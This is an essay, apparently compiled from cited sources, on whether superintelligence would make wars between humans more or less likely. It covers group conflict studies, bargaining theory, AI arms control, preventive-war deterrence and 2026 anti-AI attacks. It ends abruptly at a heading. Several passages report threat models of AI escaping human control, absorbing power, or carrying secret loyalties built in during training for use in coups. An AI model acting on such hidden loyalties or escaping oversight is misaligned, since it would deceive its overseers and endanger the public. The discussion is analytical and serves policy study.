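Critics suggested that participants discriminated because they thought the experimenters expected it. Tajfel and Turner reply that very few participants guessed the hypothesis, and some of those did not act on it. They add that the critics would still have to explain why a hint about groups makes people compete instead of share. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, describe a 2025 study that found such favouritism, to varying degrees, in all 20 countries it covered.

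Favouring one's own group is very different from attacking another. The boys in Tajfel's experiments couldn't hit the other boys, or even find out who they were. They favoured their own side when handing out both rewards and penalties, but later studies have had mixed results on whether people are as biased with penalties. In 2008 the psychologist Nir Halevy and his colleagues gave people money they could use to help their own group, with or without harming a rival group. Most chose to help without doing harm.

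Working with Rupert Brown, Turner also found that children treated another group less fairly when its performance was relevant to comparisons with their own group. This supports the argument that groups fight less when they seek status in different ways. Losers may accept that the winners are better, as long as they think the contest was fair.

### What happened at Robbers Cave

Sherif's 1954 camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma came closer to a real fight. He chose 22 healthy, well-adjusted boys who did not know each other and kept them in two separate groups for about a week. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) reports that each group was eager to challenge the other at baseball. The Rattlers resented hearing strangers play on "their" field even before meeting them.

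The staff then announced a tournament, with a trophy for the winning group and a medal and a four-bladed knife for each of its members. The insults began before the first game. After losing a tug-of-war the same day, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. Each group raided the other's cabin, the Eagles filled socks with rocks in case of another raid, and the staff had to break up fist fights.

The boys in Sherif's experiment ate regular meals and fought over a trophy, some knives and their pride. In the popular version, they fought because they were short of food. Big Think, for example, says that Sherif had the groups compete for it, but Sherif's own account of the conflict mentions no such contest and no shortage.

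Shortages did play a part later, when Sherif tried to make peace between the boys. Eating and watching a film together had only given them more chances to trade insults. *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that hostility faded after the boys faced several problems that neither group could solve alone. They dealt with a water shortage, pooled their resources to get a film, and, when everyone was hungry, worked together to start the only vehicle that could fetch food. Abundance could make this kind of peace harder to reach, because rich groups with capable machines would have fewer reasons to need each other.

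The adults had also encouraged the fighting. According to Perry's *The view from the boys* (2014), which draws on interviews with former campers and staff, the staff supplied the matches for burning flags. Sherif wrote only that one of the boys found some, but he admitted that the staff manipulated the scores to keep the tournament close.

Sherif's similar experiment in New York State the year before had failed. One of the staff told Perry that other staff had pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. But according to Neatorama's *A Real-life Lord of the Flies* (2018), the boys had worked out that the adults were manipulating them, and they helped put the tent back up. One boy told the counsellors, "Maybe you just wanted to see what our reactions would be." Sherif stopped the study, and in his later summary he based his conclusions on the camps of 1949 and 1954.

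The boys in 1953 had made friends across the whole camp before the staff separated them, which might explain why they would not fight. But the boys in 1949 had done the same, and Sherif still set them against each other. The three camps show that well-fed boys sometimes turn a contest into raids, but not how often they would do so without adults urging them on.

### Holy places and homelands

When two sides want something that can't be divided, one can usually pay the other to give way, which is why indivisible goods looked like a weak explanation of war earlier. But some people regard such a payment as an insult. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and their colleagues described possible peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required a painful concession, such as giving up land in the West Bank or the refugees' claim to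 return to homes in what is now Israel.

Some versions added money or other material benefits, which increased anger and support for violence among people who held the land or the claim sacred. Opposition fell when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, likewise concludes that compromise with such people is possible but money alone will not achieve it.

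The participants judged imaginary deals, and many people who approve of violence in an interview would never take part in it. But if the finding is right, abundance would do little to settle these disputes, because it mainly adds the means to pay. Worshippers, for example, would still want the original shrine even if machines could build a perfect copy.

Disputes over holy places have helped to start wars. The Crimean War of 1853–56 grew partly out of a quarrel over the rights of Catholics and Orthodox Christians at shrines in Jerusalem and Bethlehem, though Russia's wider ambitions in the Ottoman Empire mattered more. But rivals can also learn to share a shrine, as six Christian denominations do at the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, under rules that date from Ottoman times. Monks there have come to blows over a procession and over where one of them put his chair, but these fights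 are small enough for the police to handle.

Homelands can be as hard to give up. The political scientist Nadav Shelef found in 2016 that states were more likely to fight after losing land they had called their homeland than after losing other land. Such attachments can fade, however. Many West Germans refused for decades to accept the loss of Germany's lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, but in 1990 reunited Germany confirmed the border with Poland by treaty.

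### Who makes the rules

Only a few people can govern a country at a time, and everyone else has to live under their laws. How often people fight over who governs is hard to measure. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), for example, counts a conflict involving a state only if the sides disagree about government or territory, so its figures can't show that these are what people most often fight about.

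The American Civil War is a more useful test. In 1860 the United States was one of the richest countries in the world, and the largest slaveholders in the South were among its richest people. Abraham Lincoln did not propose to abolish slavery where it already existed, and he was willing to accept a constitutional amendment protecting it there. Southern states seceded anyway, largely because their leaders expected the free states to outnumber them and change the rules later. They were also protecting a fortune in enslaved people, so political control was not their only motive. But neither their wealth nor Lincoln's assurances about the present could remove their fear of losing power later.

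Superintelligence could raise the stakes if the first people to control it could fix the rules for a very long time. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss this danger in the Forethought essay on compromise. A majority could ban whatever a minority valued most, and the ban could bind later generations.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people might agree less about morality as they became richer. People with very different ideals now agree that health and wealth are good, because both help with almost any aim. Once everyone had plenty of both, people would pursue their differing final aims. Someone who wanted a life of pure pleasure and someone who wanted to achieve chosen goals would try to build increasingly different worlds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten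 metres, but not after a hundred miles. Such people might also disagree about whether AI systems had rights.

Groups that wanted different laws could live apart, and abundance would make moving cheap. But separation works only if each group can tolerate what the other does elsewhere. Many American Northerners could not tolerate slavery, even though they lived hundreds of miles from the nearest plantation.

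### Claims in space

Space offers more room, but not an unlimited amount. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that spacecraft leaving now could eventually reach only about 20 billion galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries the rest away too fast. This limit would matter to a group with linear preferences, but not to someone who wanted only a comfortable life.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they mine there. Nobody has fought over land in space, so the evidence has to come from claims on Earth. European powers divided most of Africa between the 1880s and 1914 without going to war with each other over it, though they killed great numbers of Africans. In 1959 twelve states signed a treaty that froze all claims to Antarctica, and the treaty has held. But Antarctica was worth little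 to any of them, and its climate discouraged settlers.

The most dangerous time might be just before the first group left. If that group could gain a lead that nobody would ever close, its rivals would have a reason to start a preventive war while its ships were still on the ground. The only reason to hurry would be the fear that someone else will go first. By Ord's estimate, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe slips out of range each year, so a century of negotiation would put only about one part in 50 million out of reach.

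The groups would also have to negotiate before they spread out. Tomasik points out that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, is 110 million light-years across. A message from its edge would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and the reply would take just as long.

### Trades and threats

Groups with different values could sometimes divide the universe so that each got nearly everything it wanted. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of environmentalists, who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems, and utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could have the Earth and the utilitarians the distant galaxies. Philosophers call this moral trade, because people do it to improve the world as they see it, not to enrich themselves.

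Tomasik considers a harder case where both sides care about the same wild animals. One side wants to preserve ecosystems as they are, while the other wants to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each has an even chance of winning a struggle for control. Victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat is worth nothing, so fighting is worth 50 on average. Suppose they agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects and others that the first side cares about least. This deal might be worth 60 to each side, which would make it better than fighting even if war destroyed nothing. In most of the earlier examples, a deal was possible only because war would destroy something.

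Trade helps less when both sides want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both value worship above all but follow different gods. Each would gain more from trading with someone who cares mainly about nature than with the other worshipper.

Some groups might even prefer gambling to sharing. Suppose a group values one enormous, happy brain by the square of its size. A brain made from half of all matter would be worth only a quarter as much to the group as one made from all of it, so the group would rather take a 50% chance of getting everything than accept half. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare.

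Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes another kind of trade, which could work even when everyone has linear preferences. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of happy civilisation. If they all agree to create happy civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so the result is a thousand times better for everyone. But each person would do better still by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. A government could tax everyone to pay for the shared goal, but people would then have a reason to fight over who ran the government. The trade also depends on people sharing some goal.

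Threats could destroy much of the value that trade might create. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world becomes much worse in his eyes. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used for good and may invite further threats. On moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, the suffering from a few carried-out threats could outweigh most of the good in the future.

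This danger is theoretical. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied it closely and that little public research exists, partly because writing about such threats might encourage them. Such extortion need not lead to war, since Bob might give in every time. The people who cared most about the suffering of others could then end up with the least power to prevent it.

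## Would superintelligence keep the peace between humans or help them fight?

People who wanted rank, holy places or control of the law could still settle most of their quarrels without war if they agreed on who would win and trusted each other to keep a deal. Superintelligence could make that agreement and trust easier or harder to achieve. Suppose AI does what its owners tell it, so only humans can start a war.

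This assumption may be wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably prove they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that superhuman AI would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built it. If this is right, none of the states racing to build it could keep the power they are competing for.

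### A forecast both sides could believe

In 1904 Russia was almost certain that it would beat Japan, while Japan put its own chances at fifty-fifty. An AI that both governments trusted could have brought their estimates together, even if its forecast was wrong. Two sides that share a mistaken forecast can still find a settlement they both prefer to war, though one of them will get less than its real strength could have won.

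In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether a fast race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, would be dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks AGI could help keep the peace through forecasting. Governments and companies would build their own simulators but agree on common tests and assumptions, and leaders could use them to see how a rival might interpret a blockade before ordering one. She thinks the period before such systems arrive is the most dangerous, when nobody knows what anyone else has. Getting through it quickly and openly might then be safer than prolonging it.

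But the most important facts about a coming war are secret, as Japan's plans were. Both sides could give their secrets to a trusted AI that reported only the odds, but each would have a reason to lie to it, because a more favourable forecast would bring better terms. Fearon, another contributor to the volume, points out that mathematicians have proved that no procedure can get people to reveal their true preferences in every kind of collective decision. An AI could check claims about troops and weapons by inspecting them, but it would have more trouble measuring how much loss a government was willing to bear.

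Fearon also doubts that leaders could tell a good forecast from a misleading one, because no test data exist for a war between two particular states. This may be too pessimistic, since an AI that had correctly predicted many battles elsewhere would deserve some trust. A more practical problem is that each government might consult its own AI, and their forecasts could easily differ. Forethought's essay on compromise predicts that people will rely on different superintelligent advisers, trained in different ways.

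Uncertainty can also keep the peace. Fearon suggests that if each side feared the other had hacked its weapons and communications, both would be less sure that a complicated attack would work. He calls this a mild force for peace.

### Inspectors that keep secrets

States often refuse to sign arms treaties because they can't check whether the other side is cheating, and because letting inspectors in means exposing their own secrets. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations inspections for banned weapons in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

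*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests using AI inspectors. An AI could examine a site, report only whether it had found a violation, and then have its memory wiped, which nobody can do to a human inspector. The host would still want proof that the AI could not secretly send data home, and the other side would want proof that the host had not tampered with the AI.

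AI itself is especially hard to inspect. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Armies and ordinary businesses use much the same chips and software, so an inspector would have to look deep into both. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

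Miles Brundage, another contributor, suggests tracking how computing power is used. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so if a country owns a million chips and can show what 950,000 of them were doing, it has at most 50,000 left for secret work. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, which is feasible while only a few companies make the best ones.

But software keeps getting more efficient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, after three years the 50,000 hidden chips could train a model that would have needed 1.35 million chips at the start, more than the country's whole original stock. A treaty based on chip counts would therefore have to become stricter every year.

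### Promises that enforce themselves

In the earlier example of a commitment problem, A could gain 32% of the good every year by breaking its word once it became the stronger side. If an enforcer took more than this from A whenever A cheated, B could believe A's promise and would have no reason to attack.

Software can already do this with digital money. Two parties lock up funds in a program, which pays them out when an agreed event occurs. But a program can't make an army leave a province, so A would have to deposit something valuable where it couldn't take it back by force, and that would become harder as A grew stronger. An AI with its own army could compel A to keep the deal, but then the two sides would have built something more powerful than either of them.

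Rival states would also have to trust whoever built an AI enforcer. For decades, more than a hundred governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company, and they read many of its customers' messages. Rival states could build the enforcer together, but this would help only if each could detect any loyalty the other had hidden in it during training, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

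### One power above the rest

Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, strong enough to prevent any challenge to its rule. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. Freud had similarly told Einstein that only a central authority could end war, but superintelligence might give such an authority far better means of enforcement.

Japan once came close to this on a smaller scale. After more than a century of civil wars, the Tokugawa family defeated its last major rivals in 1615, and the country then had about 250 years with very little war. The regime kept most commoners disarmed and made the regional lords leave their wives and heirs in the capital as hostages. It banned Christianity and almost all travel abroad. When peasants, many of them Christians, rebelled in 1637, its armies killed tens of thousands. The peace broke down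 in the 1860s, after some of the outlying lords had acquired modern Western weapons.

A superintelligent regime might not have this weakness, since it could watch everyone and stop rivals from arming. There would then be no war, but people would also have no remedy for a bad government. The regime's violence against its own people might not count as war. The Soviet government executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, when it was not fighting any major war.

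Some readers of early drafts of the Forethought essay thought that even a world dictator might do well, because he could learn what was truly good and would then want to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced. People who begin with different values can reflect for a long time, make no mistakes and still end up with very different values. A dictator might also have no interest in acting on advice about what is good.

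A more limited authority could forbid war and leave everything else alone. Its limits would last only if nobody could rewrite them, and rival groups would have a strong reason to fight over the power to rewrite them. The period before the authority was fully in place could be the most dangerous, because any state about to lose its independence might attack while it still could.

### When one state pulls ahead

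Superintelligence could also shift power between states, and a fast shift is much more dangerous than a slow one. In the earlier example, B attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 70% to 30% in one year.

Suppose B's chance falls by six points a year instead, until it reaches 30%. For B, war now is still worth 5.6 times the good's yearly value over ten years. But A can match this by giving B about 99% of the good in the first year, 90% in the second, 80% in the third and so on, down to 24%. This avoids war even though B loses just as much power in the end.

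The slow shift takes about seven years. If AI sped up history tenfold, the shift would take about eight months, and A would have far less time to compensate B.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it might gain the power to dominate them, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either risk gives the rivals a reason to stop the project, and they could do so with anything from secret cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should therefore expect sabotage, which should deter it from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

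The paper cites two precedents from the nuclear age. In the 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. Neither led to an attack, and the United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without going to war. Israel did carry out a preventive strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States can.

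Critics of MAIM worry that sabotage would escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and reassurance, and making societies more resilient.

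Deterrence also requires rivals to notice a project in time. Unlike a nuclear test, a software breakthrough may leave no visible trace. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China would probably have time to respond if AI took months or years to become superintelligent, though a sudden advance in algorithms could surprise it.

### How likely is a preventive war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper later published by the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They thought states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The bargaining model suggests this is because a state that has just acquired AGI is at its strongest, and its advantage will shrink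 as others catch up.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the published version, which finds that the danger rises if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and rises further if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Clark points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could therefore make them more likely to attack.

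RAND's study proposes that states spread out and harden their data centres, so that an attack would achieve less. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects are easy to sabotage. The United States and China each have reason to fear both an attack, which hardening would guard against, and the other's dominance, which would be easier to prevent if data centres stayed vulnerable.

Fearon thinks leaders have less to fear from falling behind in AI than they might suppose, because nuclear weapons would still protect them. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A state with superintelligence that wanted to disarm a large nuclear power would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a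 perfect missile shield would not be enough, since an enemy could smuggle a bomb in by boat. In the bargaining model, if war would destroy 90% of what the two sides are fighting over, even a side certain to lose could keep up to 90% of it in a settlement.

Fearon's argument is fairly robust because it does not depend on AI being less clever than its supporters expect. But Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons would soon be useless might still attack. He adds that China may not want to attack, since it could let American companies do the difficult work and then copy them.

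### Armies without soldiers

In October 1918 German admirals planned a last attack on the British fleet, although Germany had already lost the war. The sailors refused to put to sea, whereas obedient machines would have followed the order. The mutiny spread across the country, and within two weeks the Kaiser had fled and the fighting had stopped.

Rulers have always had to persuade, pay or frighten large numbers of people into fighting for them, and those people could desert or turn their weapons on the ruler. A robot army would remove that constraint and spare the ruler's side the deaths that discourage war. McDonald's work on the capitalist peace, discussed earlier, suggests that rulers are also more dangerous when they don't need their citizens' taxes. A government that owned a robot army and the machines that produced its wealth would not need its citizens to fight or pay taxes.

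The possibility that soldiers will refuse orders has never restrained war very much, since millions of men obeyed their orders in 1914. Human soldiers also commit massacres that engineers might design machines to refuse, though someone would have to decide which orders the machines refused. No state has yet replaced its soldiers with machines. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones, but people build, repair and direct them, and both armies have still suffered huge losses.

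### Taking over a state with few helpers

Coups also depend on people's obedience. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when officers come to believe that everyone else will go along with it, which is why plotters hurry to capture broadcasting stations.

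Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make such persuasion unnecessary. A head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI company could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The loyalty might also be secret, built in during training and hard to detect. Or a small group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a takeover. Fearon cites the paper's warning in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

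Nobody has taken over a state in this way, and a quick coup might kill too few people to count as a war. But fear of one could lead to violence, because a faction that expected its opponents to gain control of the machines would have a reason to act first. Foreign governments would also care who controlled the leading AI. Fearon remarks that if AI gave its owners godlike powers, racing to get those powers would make little sense, because people could not safely trust even their own government with them.

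A government could reduce the danger by training military AI to obey the law rather than any one person, and by letting several independent bodies inspect it. These safeguards would have to be in place before anyone could use AI to block them.

### The transition and what comes after

Preventive war is mainly a danger during the transition, when power is shifting and nobody is sure who is ahead. Leaders might also have very little time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real talks, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice. AI advisers could speed up the analysis, but people would still need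 time to consult each other and check whether a warning was false.

Slowing down would help, but no country wants to do it alone. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon argue that if the advantage of being first seems to outweigh the risks of racing, each country may race whatever the other does, even if both would prefer a slower pace. Brundage warns that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the policies of three leading AI companies let them relax their safeguards if competitors do.

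In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) accept that governments may not be able to control the pace of the AI race. They advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster however the race goes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing for rivals' new weapons.

Wars between countries would probably become less common once power stopped shifting. The motive for preventive war would fade, and governments would have had time to test their forecasts and inspection methods. The Cold War offers some support for this. The worst crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, over Berlin and Cuba, came before 1963, while both sides were still working out the implications of nuclear weapons. But their later rivalry still included wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan that killed millions.

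The transition might also never end, if each new advance gave a different country the lead. If it did end, the result could as easily be a dictatorship as a stable balance between free states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some protections, such as agreements to share power, will be feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to advance very rapidly.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

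The United States and China have begun to talk about these dangers, but they have settled very little. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence, but did not go into what the word meant. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

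Bessent's wording leaves the agreement's scope unclear. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in any military decision, but also that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The second rule would let AI carry out smaller attacks autonomously. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement still goes further than the 2024 understanding, in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

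Such a rule could keep a machine from starting a war by mistake, but it would not stop humans from ordering a preventive war. The announcements also included no inspections and no limit on how fast either country develops AI. The competition has continued, and the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. A country denied chips may conclude that it is about to fall behind for good, much as Japan did when it lost American oil in 1941, although China can make its own chips.

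On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will accept in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts. First, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and intervene. Second, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts would check developers' work. Fourth, AI would be used for good purposes such as medicine and kept out of the hands of "bad actors".

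No other country had agreed to the compact by early December. Britain is pursuing it ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, says that Burnham has little time to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

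The four parts mostly concern AI that escapes control or helps criminals. None explicitly limits what a government may do with AI that obeys it, such as building a robot army or sabotaging a rival's data centres. The independent checks could still help prevent war, because countries that had learned to inspect each other's AI companies for safety would have some practice at the inspections an arms treaty would need.

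## Would humans pick a fight with AI?

A state that bombed a rival's data centres would still be fighting the rival rather than AI. But people could also come to hate AI itself. In the bargaining model, hatred makes a settlement harder to reach, because people who want an enemy to suffer count some of the harm done by war as a gain. A politician who could win votes by promising to destroy AI would have less reason to avoid a fight. People might also attack AI without hating it, to stop it growing too strong.

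Nobody has fought a war against AI, so the evidence about human ill will toward it comes from attacks on the AI industry, from workers who broke machines two centuries ago, and from experiments in which people play games with computers.

### The attacks of 2026

In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". The shots woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son but injured neither, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Gibson had voted for a data centre in his district. Police believed the shooting was isolated and targeted, according to the local broadcaster WFYI (2026).

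Four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate on fire but hurt nobody, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors allege in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. They say he was carrying kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

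The San Francisco District Attorney also brought state charges (*Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). The man has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Gunfire near the same house two days later was probably not a second attack, though it looked like one. Police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), and OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman.

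In September, vandals smashed several windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed graffiti on the building. Police believe about ten people took part, according to *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that vandals damaged an AI company's building nearby, that one slogan read "burn the data centers", and that police released the woman they had arrested. Wilkins' headline exaggerates, since police described broken windows and graffiti but no ransacking. If the vandals feared AI, Mila was an odd target, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI's dangers.

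The largest incident took place in Amsterdam on 6 November, when protesters broke into the building site of a data centre that Microsoft will lease. Some climbed a crane and let off flares while others clashed with police, who detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing, according to *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026). Police had earlier taken break-in tools from some protesters and let them go on to demonstrate peacefully, according to *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* (Tom's Hardware). Police later reported damage to the site and found suspected stolen goods in some protesters' belongings.

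Threats are probably more common than attacks. The treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan resigned in May over death threats connected with a huge data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The sender of one message hoped that the township's board members would die of Lyme disease, according to the Miami Herald. In June the authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior officials at a sporting event at the White House, according to the Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism. The plotters had a range of grievances, including data centres' use of water.

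None of these attacks killed anyone, and none was a war in the sense used here. The targets were executives, officials and buildings. The closest people have come to attacking AI systems themselves is probably burning driverless taxis. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set one on fire in February 2024, and demonstrators in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025, though their quarrel was with other humans over immigration raids.

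### Meetings, marches and votes

Most opposition to AI is lawful. Residents of American farming towns and suburbs have packed once-quiet municipal meetings to demand that officials reject data centres (Fortune, 2026). On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

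Demonstrations are growing too. The *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) from ACLED, which tracks political violence and protest, records a sharp rise in protests against data centres and one act of violence against a public official in April. Campaigners planned events in 15 European countries during the weekend of the Amsterdam break-in. Corder and Naishadham report that a dozen people gathered outside a data centre near Berlin and about 100 outside the Polish parliament. More than 1,000 had marched in Milan the month before.

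Fear of AI is far more widespread than violence over it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That would be nearly 200 million adults, one of whom is accused of trying to kill an AI executive. Worry about a distant danger rarely drives people to violence, and most people may think an attack would do no good because other companies would continue the work.

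Still, a small number of attackers can have a lot of support. After the Indianapolis shooting, one person wrote in a popular reply to a Heatmap reporter's post that they would vote to acquit the gunman if called to the jury. The most popular replies on social media are a poor sample of public opinion, and approving of a crime online is much easier than committing one. But such replies could encourage someone who is already considering an attack.

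### What people are angry about

Residents who oppose a data centre mostly complain about its effects on their own lives. One told local media that consumers, not the developer, would pay for the infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Others worry about water and air pollution. A report from Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, found that Republican officials tend to object to tax breaks and strain on the power grid, while Democrats emphasise environmental effects (Spotlight PA, 2026). Opponents at the same meeting may also have come because they dislike bright lights at night or fear for human survival.

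In Amsterdam, much of the protesters' anger was about wars between humans. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* that a climate and justice group organised the protest, and that pro-Palestinian activists joined because Microsoft has acknowledged selling software to the Israeli military. A spokesman for the organisers said the site would be used for surveillance, AI warfare and low-quality AI content. He seems to have seen AI as a weapon used by people he opposed.

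Fear of extinction is clearest in the San Francisco case, where the suspect had allegedly written about "our impending extinction". This motive comes closest to hostility towards AI itself, though he allegedly attacked the people who build it.

Nobody in these cases is reported to have acted over a lost job, although 71% of Americans in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Anger over jobs may come later if AI does cause those losses, since workers have attacked machines over their livelihoods before.

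### What the Luddites wanted

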